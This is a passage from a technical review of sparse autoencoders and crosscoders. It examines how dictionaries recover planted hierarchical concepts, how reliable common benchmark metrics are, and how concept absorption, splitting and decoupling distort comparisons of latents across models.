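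The Matryoshka SAE recovers the planted concepts best but reconstructs worse than three of the others. This agrees with the toy results, in which nesting kept parent latents firing when a child was present.

An L0 of 25 should suit a dictionary that learns the 4,096 most frequent concepts, since an average of 25 of them occur in each input. But BatchTopK and JumpReLU have much better F1 scores at an L0 of 20, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute to absorption. A likely explanation is that an absorbing dictionary needs fewer than 25 active latents, so an L0 of 25 makes it fire some latents where their concepts are absent. The Matryoshka SAE, which absorbs less, does better at 25. Across all the architectures, a higher L0 raises recall and lowers precision.

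Logistic regression probes, classifiers trained on the planted labels, reached an average F1 of 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent concepts, so the activations contain enough information to do better. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the weakness lies in the SAEs, since the concepts here are linear directions. But the probes had the labels, while the SAEs had to find the concepts without them and had only a quarter as many latents as there were concepts. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, report a bleaker result from a different synthetic data set, where three of four architectures recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. The 7–9% is a share of recovered features, so it isn't comparable with an average cosine.

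The published results don't show whether dictionaries merge a family at one size and split it at another, because every dictionary has 4,096 latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose that size because real SAEs also have fewer latents than the model has concepts. They also don't break the scores down by level of the hierarchy. Even a breakdown by level would mix the effect of hierarchy with that of frequency, because the 4,096 most frequent concepts include all 2,688 parents, 1,408 of the leaves and none of the flat concepts. The closest evidence is a run with deeper trees, in which each parent had two children and the trees went down six levels. The Matryoshka SAE again had the best MCC and F1.

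### Better reconstruction without the planted concepts

Matching Pursuit SAEs have the best reconstruction in the table and the worst F1. An ordinary encoder computes all its latents at once. Matching Pursuit picks the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder until it has selected the allowed number of latents. Each choice can therefore correct errors left by earlier ones.

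To find out where the extra accuracy came from, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of concepts fixed. Fewer dimensions mean more accidental overlap between directions. As the overlap grew, the other architectures explained less variance. Matching Pursuit explained more, but its MCC and F1 fell. It had learned to use the overlap to fit the activations.

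At an L0 of 25, about 17% of the dictionary's latents are redundant, meaning they add no concepts to those it already tracks. One-to-one matching against a cleaner dictionary would probably leave many of these latents without a good counterpart.

### Checking common metrics against the planted truth

Researchers can't compute MCC or true F1 on real language models, so they rely on indirect metrics. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested three of these metrics on the synthetic benchmark, using 35 trained SAEs from the five architectures at seven values of L0. It also included a perfect dictionary, built from the first 4,096 planted directions, and some deliberately damaged ones.

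Sparse probing trains a classifier on a few latents and measures how well it detects a concept. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents most important for one concept and checks that this doesn't impair detection of related concepts. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that confuses two concepts and tests whether removing latents for the unwanted concept corrects it. The table gives the Spearman correlations between each metric's ranking of the trained SAEs and their rankings by MCC and by F1, for concepts among the 4,096 most frequent.

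| Metric | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, 16 latents | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing did best, although it stops distinguishing good dictionaries from mediocre ones. With 16 latents, accuracy on single concepts was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP did badly on a test with four sibling concepts under one parent, which involves hierarchy directly. At its standard setting of 10 latents, it tended to rank SAEs lower when their latents fired more accurately. SCR at the same setting agrees fairly well with MCC, but it scored the perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Its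 correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed the frequencies or strengths of the planted concepts, though he trained only five SAEs for each variant.

Chanin shuffled the decoder directions in a real dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, so that each latent kept its firing pattern but received another latent's direction. The shuffled dictionary scored 0.857 on sparse probing, and the intact one scored 0.858. The score for automated interpretation, in which a language model describes latents and predicts when they fire, was 0.790 for both. A good score on either metric is therefore no evidence that decoder directions are right, and no reason to expect latents to match by decoder cosine.

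The audit left out SAEBench's absorption metric because it measures one particular failure rather than overall quality. That metric is the most relevant one in the suite for parent and child concepts, but the audit gives no evidence on whether it tracks absorption of planted concepts.

### What recovery guarantees about agreement

If two dictionaries both recover a planted concept, one might expect them to agree with each other about it. How far they must agree follows from a short calculation, which none of the works cited here supplies. Suppose two latents have decoder directions $d$ and $d'$ of length one, with cosines $a$ and $b$ to the same planted direction $p$. Each can be written as a part along $p$ and an error at right angles to it:

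$$d = a\,p + \sqrt{1-a^2}\;e, \qquad d' = b\,p + \sqrt{1-b^2}\;e'$$

Here $e$ and $e'$ have length one. The cosine between the two latents is then

$$\langle d, d'\rangle = ab + \sqrt{1-a^2}\,\sqrt{1-b^2}\;\langle e, e'\rangle$$

and since $\langle e, e'\rangle$ can't be lower than $-1$,

$$\langle d, d'\rangle \;\ge\; ab - \sqrt{1-a^2}\,\sqrt{1-b^2}$$

| Cosine of each latent with the planted direction | Lowest possible cosine with each other | Cosine if the errors are unrelated |
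|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Two dictionaries can therefore both recover a concept with a cosine of 0.9, yet their latents for it may not match at a cutoff of 0.7. Both cosines must be at least 0.92 to guarantee a match. If the errors are unrelated, 0.84 is enough. If each latent had a cosine of 0.79 with the concept, the average for the best architecture in the benchmark, the cosine between the two latents would be 0.63 with unrelated errors and could be as low as 0.26 with related ones.

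Two latents in the fruit family reach the lower limit. The absorbing apple latent, along $(u+f)/\sqrt2$, and the latent with a negative fruit component, along $(u-f)/\sqrt2$, each have a cosine of 0.71 with the true apple direction, but they are at right angles to each other.

In practice, two dictionaries rarely make opposite or unrelated errors. Dictionaries trained with the same recipe probably make similar errors, such as absorbing the same child concepts. Opposite errors are more likely when the recipes differ.

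The same bound holds for activation similarity, which is also a cosine, and therefore for two different models, provided that the experimenter planted the concept in the same inputs for both. There is also a version for the benchmark's F1. If only the overlap in firing counts, two latents that each have an F1 of $F$ for the same concept have an activation similarity of at least

$$3 - \frac{2}{F}$$

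when $F$ is above two thirds. The worst case is two latents that never fire wrongly but miss different cases. An F1 of 0.87 guarantees 0.7, so two latents at the Matryoshka average of 0.88 would just pass. At BatchTopK's 0.73 the guarantee is only 0.26.

These guarantees apply to pairs of latents for one concept, but the benchmark's scores are averages over many latents. An MCC of 0.79 could mean that every latent scores 0.79, or that some are nearly perfect and others poor. Two dictionaries could even have a perfect MCC of 1 without sharing a concept, because each has only 4,096 latents for 16,384 concepts, though the pressure to learn frequent concepts makes this unlikely. For the same reason, similar MCCs across seeds aren't evidence that the SAEs learned the same latents, even when the standard deviation over five seeds is as small as 0.0003, as it is for BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 25.

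### Using the benchmark to compare two dictionaries

The published scores compare each dictionary only with the planted concepts, but the benchmark could also measure how often a matching method makes mistakes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso have released trained SAEs, so a first comparison may not need new training. Training a new SAE takes them 15 to 20 minutes on one H100 GPU.

A researcher would take two dictionaries trained on the same planted data, perhaps with different sizes or L0s, and use both direction and firing to identify which planted concepts each has recovered. The researcher would then match the dictionaries without using the planted concepts, as would be necessary in a real model. Both dictionaries describe the same activations, so every planted concept that this match labels unshared is falsely unshared. Checking the match against the planted concepts would show whether one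 dictionary has no latent for the concept, or both have one and the matching method failed to pair them. It would also show which pairs are wrong because their two latents track different concepts.

Researchers should break down the rate of false reports by level and control for frequency. The generator lets them create their own data sets, so they could give flat concepts the same frequencies the tree concepts have in practice and rerun the comparison. If parents go unmatched more often than flat concepts of equal frequency, the hierarchy is responsible.

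The result will depend on how closely a latent must align with a planted direction to count as recovering the concept. With a lenient standard, such as a cosine of 0.8, two latents may fail to match only because their directions are imprecise. If both must have a cosine of at least 0.93 with the planted direction, their cosine with each other is at least 0.73. If they then go unmatched at a cutoff of 0.7, either a competing latent was matched to one of them, or they scored too low on a measure that uses firing patterns.

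## Planted shared concepts in two models, with dictionaries trained apart

All dictionaries trained on *SynthSAEBench* receive the same activations, so any disagreement between two of them comes from training. Dictionaries trained on two separate models can also disagree because each model represents concepts in its own coordinates and may leave some out. Several groups have therefore planted the same concepts in two or more small models and measured how much of the shared content a comparison detects. Dictionaries help a good deal in these experiments, but the planted concepts mostly have no parents or children.

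### Models with the same concepts can look unrelated

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, begin with the models' neurons, before any dictionary. Let the matrix $Z$ hold the strength of every planted concept on every input. The neurons of two models, $a$ and $b$, are then mixtures of the same concepts:

$$Y_a = Z A_a, \qquad Y_b = Z A_b$$

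Each column of $A_a$ or $A_b$ gives the weights of the concepts in one neuron. If the concepts are uncorrelated and equally scaled, the correlation between two neurons is an entry of $A_a^\top A_b$. One-to-one matching of neurons gives a perfect score only if both models use the same mixtures, apart from their order and sign.

If a neuron in one model responds to a single concept and its best partner in the other model mixes three concepts equally, their correlation is $1/\sqrt 3 = 0.58$, even though both models represent the concept. If one model combines concepts 1 and 2 in one neuron and 3 and 4 in another, while the other model combines 2 with 3 and 4 with 5, the best partners share one of their two concepts and correlate at 0.5.

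By the square-root rule, a whole parent latent and one of three equal pieces of it also have a similarity of 0.58. A dictionary is meant to undo the mixing in the neurons, but one that splits a parent into three brings back the same loss of similarity for that concept.

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, derive similar results for scores that compare whole layers. One of these, representational similarity analysis (RSA), measures how similar each pair of inputs looks inside each model and then correlates the two sets of similarities. Here a model turns $n$ concept strengths $z$ into $m$ neuron values $y = Az$, so the columns of $A$ are the concept directions. Let $p_{ij}$ be the inner product between the directions of concepts $i$ and $j$ in model $a$, and let $q_{ij}$ be the same quantity in model $b$. For uncorrelated concepts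 of equal variance, the RSA score between two models approaches

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} p_{ij}\, q_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} p_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} q_{ij}^2}}$$

The sums run over all $i$ and $j$, so the score depends on how the directions overlap within each model. If each model draws its directions independently from a Gaussian distribution, the expected score is about

$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

With 1,000 concepts and 100 neurons, the score is $100/1101 = 0.09$, so two models that represent exactly the same concepts would look almost unrelated. Even with 1,000 neurons the score would be only 0.50, because random directions overlap even when there is room for all of them to be at right angles. Liu and colleagues' simulations closely matched their formulas. Networks trained in similar ways may arrange their concepts more similarly than this, in which case the formula doesn't apply, because it assumes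 independent directions.

The score can rank pairs of models in the wrong order. If two models have $m$ neurons and 1,000 concepts each, and share a fraction $u$ of the concepts, the same calculation gives a score of $u\,m/(m+1001)$. Two models with 100 neurons each and all their concepts in common score 0.09, while two with 200 neurons each and only 70% in common score 0.12. Liu and colleagues found such reversals in their simulations. A low score between neurons is therefore weak evidence that two models have different concepts.

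### How far separate dictionaries restore the match

Longon and colleagues tested whether dictionaries solve this problem, using 64 planted concepts. The concepts were independent, and each was present in 10% of inputs with a strength between 0 and 1. A small network compressed the 64 values into 8, 16 or 32 neurons and was trained to reconstruct them, with errors on some concepts weighted more heavily than errors on others. For each size, the researchers trained two networks that differed only in their random starting point, then compared how the neurons combined the concepts that both networks represented. Almost every neuron had a correlation below 0.5 with its best match in the other network.

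They next trained a TopK SAE with 64 latents on each network separately and scored how well the two sets of latents matched. They used soft matching, a form of optimal transport that reduces to one-to-one matching when both sides have the same number of units. At 16 and 32 neurons, the latents matched much better than the neurons did. At 32, where both networks represented nearly all 64 concepts, the latents' score was close to 1 but didn't reach it.

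When each network had 8 neurons, the latents matched worse than the neurons. Longon and colleagues suspect that these two networks had few concepts in common. If so, the low score is partly correct. The experimenters planted the concepts in the inputs, but a network with 8 neurons can't keep all of them, so some of the unmatched concepts may really belong to only one network.

Recovery may also have been harder at that size. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, suggests that recovering $k$ active concepts out of $n$ takes a number of neurons proportional to $k \ln(n/k)$. In this toy, an average of 6.4 of the 64 concepts are active, so $k \ln(n/k)$ is $6.4 \times \ln 10 \approx 14.7$. Eight neurons is well below that, 16 is slightly above and 32 is well above. This estimate is rough because nobody knows the exact constant and a network that drops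 some concepts needs fewer neurons, but it agrees with the sizes at which matching improved.

In a second test, Longon and colleagues used linear regression to predict one network's units from the other's. SAE latents generally predicted the other network's neurons better than neurons did. But predicting latents from latents worked less well than predicting neurons from neurons, except in the 32-neuron networks. They suggest that the errors of two imperfect dictionaries add up. Matching latents across models always involves both sets of errors, but in the larger toy models latents still matched one-to-one better than neurons, because the neurons matched so badly.

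The results for image models were similar. In pairs of networks trained on ImageNet from different seeds, SAE latents matched better than neurons at both layers tested in a vision transformer and at the deeper of two layers in a ResNet50. They matched worse at the ResNet's intermediate layer. Nobody knows the true concepts in these networks, so we can't confirm from the better scores that the SAEs recovered them.

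Liu and colleagues ran a larger planted test with 1,024 concepts, of which 32 or 64 were active on each input. They trained a TopK SAE with 1,024 latents on each model's activations, without using the concepts themselves. As long as the models had enough neurons, the two sets of latents were much more alike than the raw activations. Their similarity approached that of SAEs trained on the true concept strengths.

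However, the score in this test was the $R^2$ of a linear regression, which can combine many latents to predict one. A high $R^2$ shows that two dictionaries contain the same information, but they may still divide it differently between parents and children. For example, the faithful and absorbed fruit dictionaries would get a perfect $R^2$ in both directions, because a regression can add and subtract latents, yet fruit counts as unshared under one-to-one matching by activation.

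In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish translation, where one model's latents can reconstruct the other model's activations, from concept consistency, where the latents correspond one to one. They prove that the two properties are equivalent if the dictionaries reconstruct perfectly and no two sets of latent strengths decode to the same activation. A dictionary with more latents than dimensions may not meet the second condition. In their experiments, training for one property didn't reliably produce the other.

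### A shared dictionary for three planted models

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) avoids matching by training one dictionary for several models. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given latent is meant to represent the same concept in all of them. In half of the training steps, the method adds up the models' normalised latent strengths, and the latents with the highest totals fire in every model. In the other half, one randomly chosen model determines which latents fire, so that the dictionary also works when only one model is available.

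Ognev and colleagues test this in an appendix by planting 512 concepts in three synthetic models with widths of 256, 192 and 128, using five seeds for each. A single assignment of concepts to latents, used for all three models, recovered as many concepts as matching each model's SAE freely after training, giving what they call a universality ratio of 1.000. Recovery collapsed in a control without sharing. The shared dictionary also recovered the concepts better than separate SAEs did, especially in the narrowest model.

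The ratio would be 1.000 even if both methods found only half of the 512 concepts, so it doesn't show that the dictionary found them all. The appendix is a single paragraph that doesn't define the ratio or give recovery rates, dictionary sizes or a matching rule. Since the shared dictionary did better than separate SAEs, the ratio probably compares two ways of assigning concepts to the same trained latents.

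The collapse of the control is also hard to interpret. If the control imposed one assignment on separately trained SAEs, it was bound to fail, because latent 17 in one SAE has no particular relation to latent 17 in another until a matching method pairs them. In that case, the control confirms that sharing made the numbering consistent, but it doesn't show how well separate dictionaries would match after a search for partners.

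The appendix doesn't say whether any planted concepts were correlated or hierarchical. It cites *SynthSAEBench*, which can plant trees of concepts, but doesn't say whether the check used them. Even with a hierarchy, a ratio of 1.000 wouldn't rule out absorption. With a shared dictionary, the apple latent could absorb the fruit direction in all three models, and the "fruit" latent would then match completely across them even though it doesn't fire on apples.

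Sharing a dictionary doesn't prevent splitting in real models either. Ognev and colleagues also trained a shared dictionary on four language models of one to two billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. It contained two latents for the word "United". Each latent's 15 strongest activations were at the same places in the text in all four models, so the models split the word in the same way.

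### Separate dictionaries of the same four models

For comparison, Ognev and colleagues trained a separate SAE with 32,768 latents on each of these models. They paired each latent with the most correlated latent in another model's SAE, allowing latents to share a partner. The median correlation was 0.45, compared with 0.77 for two SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds. In the shared dictionary, the median correlation between models was 0.79 when each model selected its latents alone.

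By the square-root rule, a latent would score 0.45 against a partner that covered only a fifth of its activity. Different splitting could produce scores this low, but so could imprecise latents or real differences between the models. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as the separate ones, which suggests that many of the poor matches come from the dictionaries rather than the models. This evidence is limited because Ognev and colleagues trained the shared dictionary partly to make the models agree, as they acknowledge.

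They also found that some latents appeared exclusive to one model only because there was too little test text. With a sample of 20,000 tokens, 1,397 latents in the shared dictionary seemed specific to one model, meaning that only that model used them on at least 0.1% of tokens. With 100,000 tokens, 305 of these still seemed specific, 497 were shared, and 593 fell below the frequency threshold in every model. In a comparison of two real models, concepts can therefore appear unshared because the test sample is too small, which is unrelated to hierarchy.

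### Why success with flat concepts doesn't carry over

Longon and colleagues planted independent concepts. Liu and colleagues assume uncorrelated concepts in their theory, and their generator keeps the strongest concepts on each input without making any concept imply another. They leave concepts that tend to occur together to future work. Both groups gave each dictionary as many latents as there were true concepts, which removes the shortage that causes merging and the surplus that can cause splitting.

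In the theory behind these experiments, Longon and colleagues prove that two models match perfectly once an exact sparse recovery method has recovered the planted concepts from each. The theory's generality is limited because the standard guarantee for such methods assumes that the concept directions are already known. Given the directions $f$ and $u$, a recovery method can find that an apple contains both, whether or not apples always imply fruit. An SAE also has to learn the directions, and the pressure towards fewer active latents can lead it to learn $f+u$ instead of $u$.

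Independent concepts offer much less opportunity for this saving. In the 64-concept toy, any two concepts occur together in only 1% of inputs, and each occurs without the other in 90% of its cases. A latent for the combination would rarely help, and with exactly 64 latents, it would also replace a latent for one of the planted concepts. The planted directions are close to the most efficient dictionary, so training should push both SAEs toward them. This can fail when the concepts form a hierarchy.

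*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) used a single model and planted 11 parent concepts, three of which had three children each. Standard and BatchTopK SAEs both showed absorption, with the children's directions leaning towards their parents'. Adding a second model would not remove this distortion.

An average matching score could also hide the problem. Suppose 60 of 64 concepts formed 12 families of one parent and four children, and one dictionary was faithful while the other absorbed every child. If children were present in 80% of each parent's cases, every parent would score about 0.45 by activation, while the children and the four remaining concepts would score 1. The average would still be 0.90, even though matching had failed for every parent. The flat toys also scored below 1, so an average alone wouldn't show which kind of error had occurred. Longon and colleagues list absorption among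 the limitations their method inherits from SAEs.

### The missing test

A search of preprints found no experiment that plants a hierarchy in two models, trains dictionaries of different sizes on them and scores the resulting matches. The search didn't cover blog and forum posts, where researchers sometimes publish toy models first.

Several studies cover part of this test. Suvorikova and colleagues analyse absorption between two dictionaries, but both come from the same place in one model. Peng and colleagues measure how well dictionaries of different sizes recover labelled hierarchies of prefixes and cities, but they use real embeddings, where the labels aren't planted. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) plants 2,048 concepts, 5% of them exclusive to one of two simulated models, but trains one dictionary jointly on both.

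Dhimoila and colleagues come closer in one respect. Their synthetic data contain factors that are shared, partly shared or private to one source, and they score recovery and correspondence separately against the ground truth. They found that training with a translation term recovered shared factors without erasing private ones. But that term links the dictionaries during training, so the result doesn't show what happens with dictionaries trained apart.

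In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) separately train one dictionary on image embeddings and another on text embeddings from the same vision-language model, then align them. Their theory allows a concept to have different directions in the two dictionaries but assumes that concepts occur independently. On real data, they found an image latent and a text latent for baseball with a correlation of 0.67 across paired images and captions. The cosine between their directions was only 0.58, although both dictionaries share the same embedding space. Decoder cosines can therefore miss a shared concept because its direction differs between images and text, a possibility that the fruit example doesn't include.

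Some results of the missing test are predictable. Activation similarity doesn't use coordinates, so the activation scores for the three fruit dictionaries would be the same if each belonged to a different model. It isn't known how often training on two models produces such different dictionaries.

The second model would have to differ from the first by more than a rotation. Rotating every activation preserves all lengths and angles, so the second SAE would face almost the same problem as the first, and the comparison would mostly measure the effect of the random seed. A better test would draw new concept directions for the second model, or use a different width, as Ognev and colleagues did. Placing the directions directly into the activations would also ensure that both models contain every concept, which was not guaranteed in the networks with 8 neurons.

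The experimenter could then compare parents with flat concepts of equal frequency, as in the test proposed for *SynthSAEBench*, using dictionaries of equal and unequal sizes. If unequal sizes made false reports about parents more common, the gap in false-report rates between parents and flat concepts would be larger for the unequal dictionaries, after accounting for the latents that a one-to-one rule must leave unmatched.

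## Joint dictionaries for two models: shared concepts labelled as exclusive

A crosscoder needs no matching rule, because each latent's decoder shows how much the latent contributes to each model. But it may represent a shared concept with two latents, one for each model, and each latent then looks exclusive to that model.

### One latent with two decoder directions

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder as a dictionary that encodes and reconstructs several activation vectors together. The vectors can come from different layers of one model or from different models. With two models, A and B, the encoder takes both activation vectors for the same input and computes a single strength $h_j(x)$ for each latent. The decoder then uses a separate direction for each model:

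$$\hat a^A(x) = \sum_j h_j(x)\, d_j^A + b^A, \qquad \hat a^B(x) = \sum_j h_j(x)\, d_j^B + b^B$$

A latent therefore always fires at the same strength for both models, though its two directions can be unrelated and can even have different numbers of dimensions.

The decoder directions don't have length one here, because their lengths carry information. If a latent helps to reconstruct only model B, its direction in A should shrink to zero. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, measure this with the relative decoder norm:

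$$\Delta_j = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^B\rVert - \lVert d_j^A\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^A\rVert,\, \lVert d_j^B\rVert)}\right)$$

It is 0 for a latent that contributes only to A, 1 for one that contributes only to B, and 0.5 for one with equal lengths. They call a latent exclusive below 0.1 or above 0.9, and shared between 0.4 and 0.6. In an exclusive latent, then, the shorter direction has at most a fifth of the length of the longer one. In a shared latent it has at least four fifths. Latents in between belong to neither group. (Some researchers divide by the sum of the lengths instead, which shifts the scale slightly.)

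The original crosscoder has an L1 penalty that adds the two lengths:

$$\lambda \sum_j h_j(x)\left(\lVert d_j^A\rVert + \lVert d_j^B\rVert\right)$$

An alternative is to join the two directions into one vector and use its length, $\sqrt{\lVert d_j^A\rVert^2 + \lVert d_j^B\rVert^2}$. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that this version does not produce exclusive latents. Shortening a direction always reduces the sum penalty by the same amount per unit of length, so a direction that is hardly needed for one model can shrink to zero, whereas with the alternative the reduction fades as the direction gets short.

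### Two exclusive latents for the price of one shared latent

The sum also has an unwanted effect, which Minder and colleagues call latent decoupling. Suppose both models represent fruit, and one latent for it fires at strength $\alpha$, with a direction of length one in each model. Its penalty is $2\lambda\alpha$. If two latents replace it, firing at the same strength on the same inputs, one with only the A direction and the other with only the B direction, the reconstructions don't change and the penalty is still $\lambda\alpha + \lambda\alpha = 2\lambda\alpha$. The two codes therefore have the same loss, but judged by relative norm, the first contains one shared concept and the second contains two exclusive ones.

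In the paper's fuller example, the two models use a concept on overlapping but different sets of inputs. The most readable code has three latents: a shared one for the inputs on which both models use the concept, and an exclusive one for each model's remaining inputs. A code with two exclusive latents, each covering all of its own model's uses, has the same L1 loss but a higher L0, because it has two active latents instead of one where both models use the concept. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents, so it favors the three-latent code, provided the dictionary has room for the third latent.

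The L1 penalty slightly favors a pair of exclusive latents over a shared one. By firing together, the pair can produce any reconstruction that a shared latent can, with the same L1 penalty. The shared latent can't produce every reconstruction the pair can, because its contributions to the two models always have the same ratio. If fruit is relatively stronger in A on some inputs and in B on others, the pair can match both strengths exactly, while the shared latent leaves an error. The shared latent's only advantage is that it takes up one place in the dictionary rather than two, so decoupling should be more common in dictionaries with spare latents.

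A price on each active latent changes this. Suppose fruit has strength one in A, and in B its strength has mean one and variance $\sigma^2$. A shared latent with equal lengths then leaves an average squared error of $\sigma^2/2$, and it is cheaper than the pair when

$$\lambda > \frac{\sigma^2}{2}$$

This is the same threshold as for full absorption in the earlier calculation, because in both cases one latent replaces two that fire together. The replacement lowers the penalty, which makes it worthwhile to share latents between models, but within a model it also stops the parent from firing on some of its cases. Under the summed L1 penalty, sharing a latent between models no longer lowers the penalty, but merging latents within a model does, because the combined direction $f+u$ still has length $\sqrt2$ rather than 2. An L1 crosscoder can therefore absorb children into their parents' directions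 and still split concepts by model.

### Weak concepts that vanish from one model

A concept can also look exclusive because it is weaker in one model. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength one in a chat model and strength $c$ in the base model from which developers trained it, and that its latent fires at strength one whenever the concept is present. If the latent's base direction has length $b$, that direction contributes

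$$(c - b)^2 + \lambda b$$

to the loss on each such input. The minimum is at $b = c - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $c$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a concept with strength 0.2 in the base model leaves no trace in the latent's base direction. At a base strength of 0.3, the two lengths are 0.1 and 0.8, which give a relative norm of 0.94 and the label "exclusive". The true strengths would give 0.85, outside the exclusive range.

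Shrinkage is unrelated to parent and child concepts. No other latent supplies the missing direction, as one does in absorption, so the concept ends up in the base model's reconstruction error. BatchTopK doesn't penalize length, so it doesn't create pressure to shrink.

### Testing exclusive latents against the activations

Minder and colleagues test for both errors with a method they call latent scaling. They take a latent that looks exclusive to the chat model and find the multiple of its chat contribution that best fits the base model's activations:

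$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \lVert \beta\, h_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - a^{\text{base}}(x)\rVert^2$$

They do the same for the chat model's activations and take the ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{base}} / \beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. In the simplest case, the concept is either absent or present at a fixed strength, and $\beta$ is that strength multiplied by the fraction of the latent's firings on which the concept is present in that model's activations. For example, if the concept is present in the chat model whenever the latent fires, and in the base model at the same strength on 70% of those inputs, $\nu$ is 0.7. A ratio near zero indicates a concept specific to the chat model.

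Fitting the latent separately to the reconstruction of the base activation and to the reconstruction error shows which problem has occurred. If the concept appears in the reconstruction, other latents are supplying it, which indicates decoupling. If it appears in the reconstruction error, the cause is shrinkage.

The method looks for one model's direction in the other model's activations, so both models must use roughly the same coordinates. This assumption seems reasonable for a model and its fine-tuned version. In an L1 crosscoder for Gemma-2-2B and its chat version, 90% of shared latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between their directions in the two models.

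For each of five comparisons, the table shows how many latents looked exclusive to the fine-tuned model and how many of those had a ratio above 0.6. Minder and colleagues count the ones above 0.6 as wrongly labelled exclusive.

| Fine-tuned model | L1: exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
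| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

In every L1 crosscoder, about half or more of the "exclusive" latents therefore represent something the original model also has. The zeros in the last two rows are weak evidence for BatchTopK, because it produced no exclusive latents in those rows, true or false.

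The relative norm also misses some latents that seem specific to one model. In the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma, 301 latents scored below 0.2 under latent scaling. Only 134 latents passed the relative-norm cutoff of 0.9, so the cutoff excluded at least 167 of the 301.

These models have no planted concepts to check the counts against, so the counts depend on latent scaling being right. An intervention gives latent scaling some independent support. Minder and colleagues added the chat contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations and ran the remaining layers of the chat model. Over nine tokens near the start of each response, using all the latents closed 78% of the gap to the chat model's own predictions, for both types of crosscoder. They then took the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms in each crosscoder and compared the higher half with the lower half. For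 BatchTopK, the higher half closed 50% of the gap and the lower half 6%. For L1, the higher half did no better than the lower half, but ranking the same latents by latent scaling picked out the important ones. The two crosscoders had captured about the same difference between the models, but relative norms were a poor way to label it in the L1 crosscoder.

### Whether the false exclusives come from splitting or absorption

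The simplest form of decoupling should produce pairs of exclusive latents, one for each model, that point in nearly the same direction. Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9 in the L1 crosscoder for Gemma. In about 60% of them, the two latents fired mostly in different contexts, so they weren't simply duplicates.

Even if every pair contained a different chat latent, the pairs would account for only 3.4% of the 3,176. Most of the 2,132 false exclusives therefore have no such twin. Their concepts may be spread over several latents on the base model's side, which would resemble splitting, or carried by latents that mainly represent something else, which would resemble absorption. The ratios can't confirm this, because a latent can also fit the base reconstruction when its direction merely overlaps with those of other concepts.

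The fruit family shows how absorption in only one of the models could create false exclusives. Suppose the joint dictionary absorbs apples for model A but describes model B faithfully. Each latent fires on the same inputs for both models, so the dictionary needs two fruit latents, one that fires on apples for B and one that doesn't for A.

| Latent | Fires on | Direction in A | Direction in B | Relative norm |
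|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | apples | $f + u$ | $u$ | 0.35 |
| Pear | pears | $v$ | $v$ | 0.5 |
| Fruit, for A | pears and bowls | $f$ | none | 0 |
| Fruit, for B | all fruit | none | $f$ | 1 |

Judged by relative norm, each model then appears to have its own exclusive fruit concept. The apple latent falls between "shared" and "exclusive" because its direction is longer in A. If the models use the same coordinates, latent scaling would correctly identify the fruit concept as shared. Both models' activations contain $f$ whenever either fruit latent fires, so the ratio is 1.

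Training would probably rarely produce this code. The next table compares it with the two codes that treat both models alike, using the earlier frequencies of 60% apples, 20% pears and 20% bowls.

| Code | L1 penalty per apple, in units of $\lambda$ | Mean L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful for both models | 4 | 1.8 |
| Apples absorbed for A only | 3.41 | 2.2 |
| Apples absorbed for both models | 2.83 | 1.2 |

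If the two models represent fruit in the same way, both kinds of penalty favor absorbing apples in both models. The fruit latent then counts as shared, even though it never fires on apples. The same could happen in the shared dictionary for three planted models. The penalties favor absorption in A alone only if the models differ, for instance if fruit's strength on apples varies widely in B and hardly at all in A. Joint training is therefore more likely to hide absorption from the comparison than to make it look like a difference between the models. No crosscoder experiment discussed here planted a hierarchy, so this conclusion rests only on calculation.

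### One concept, used at different times

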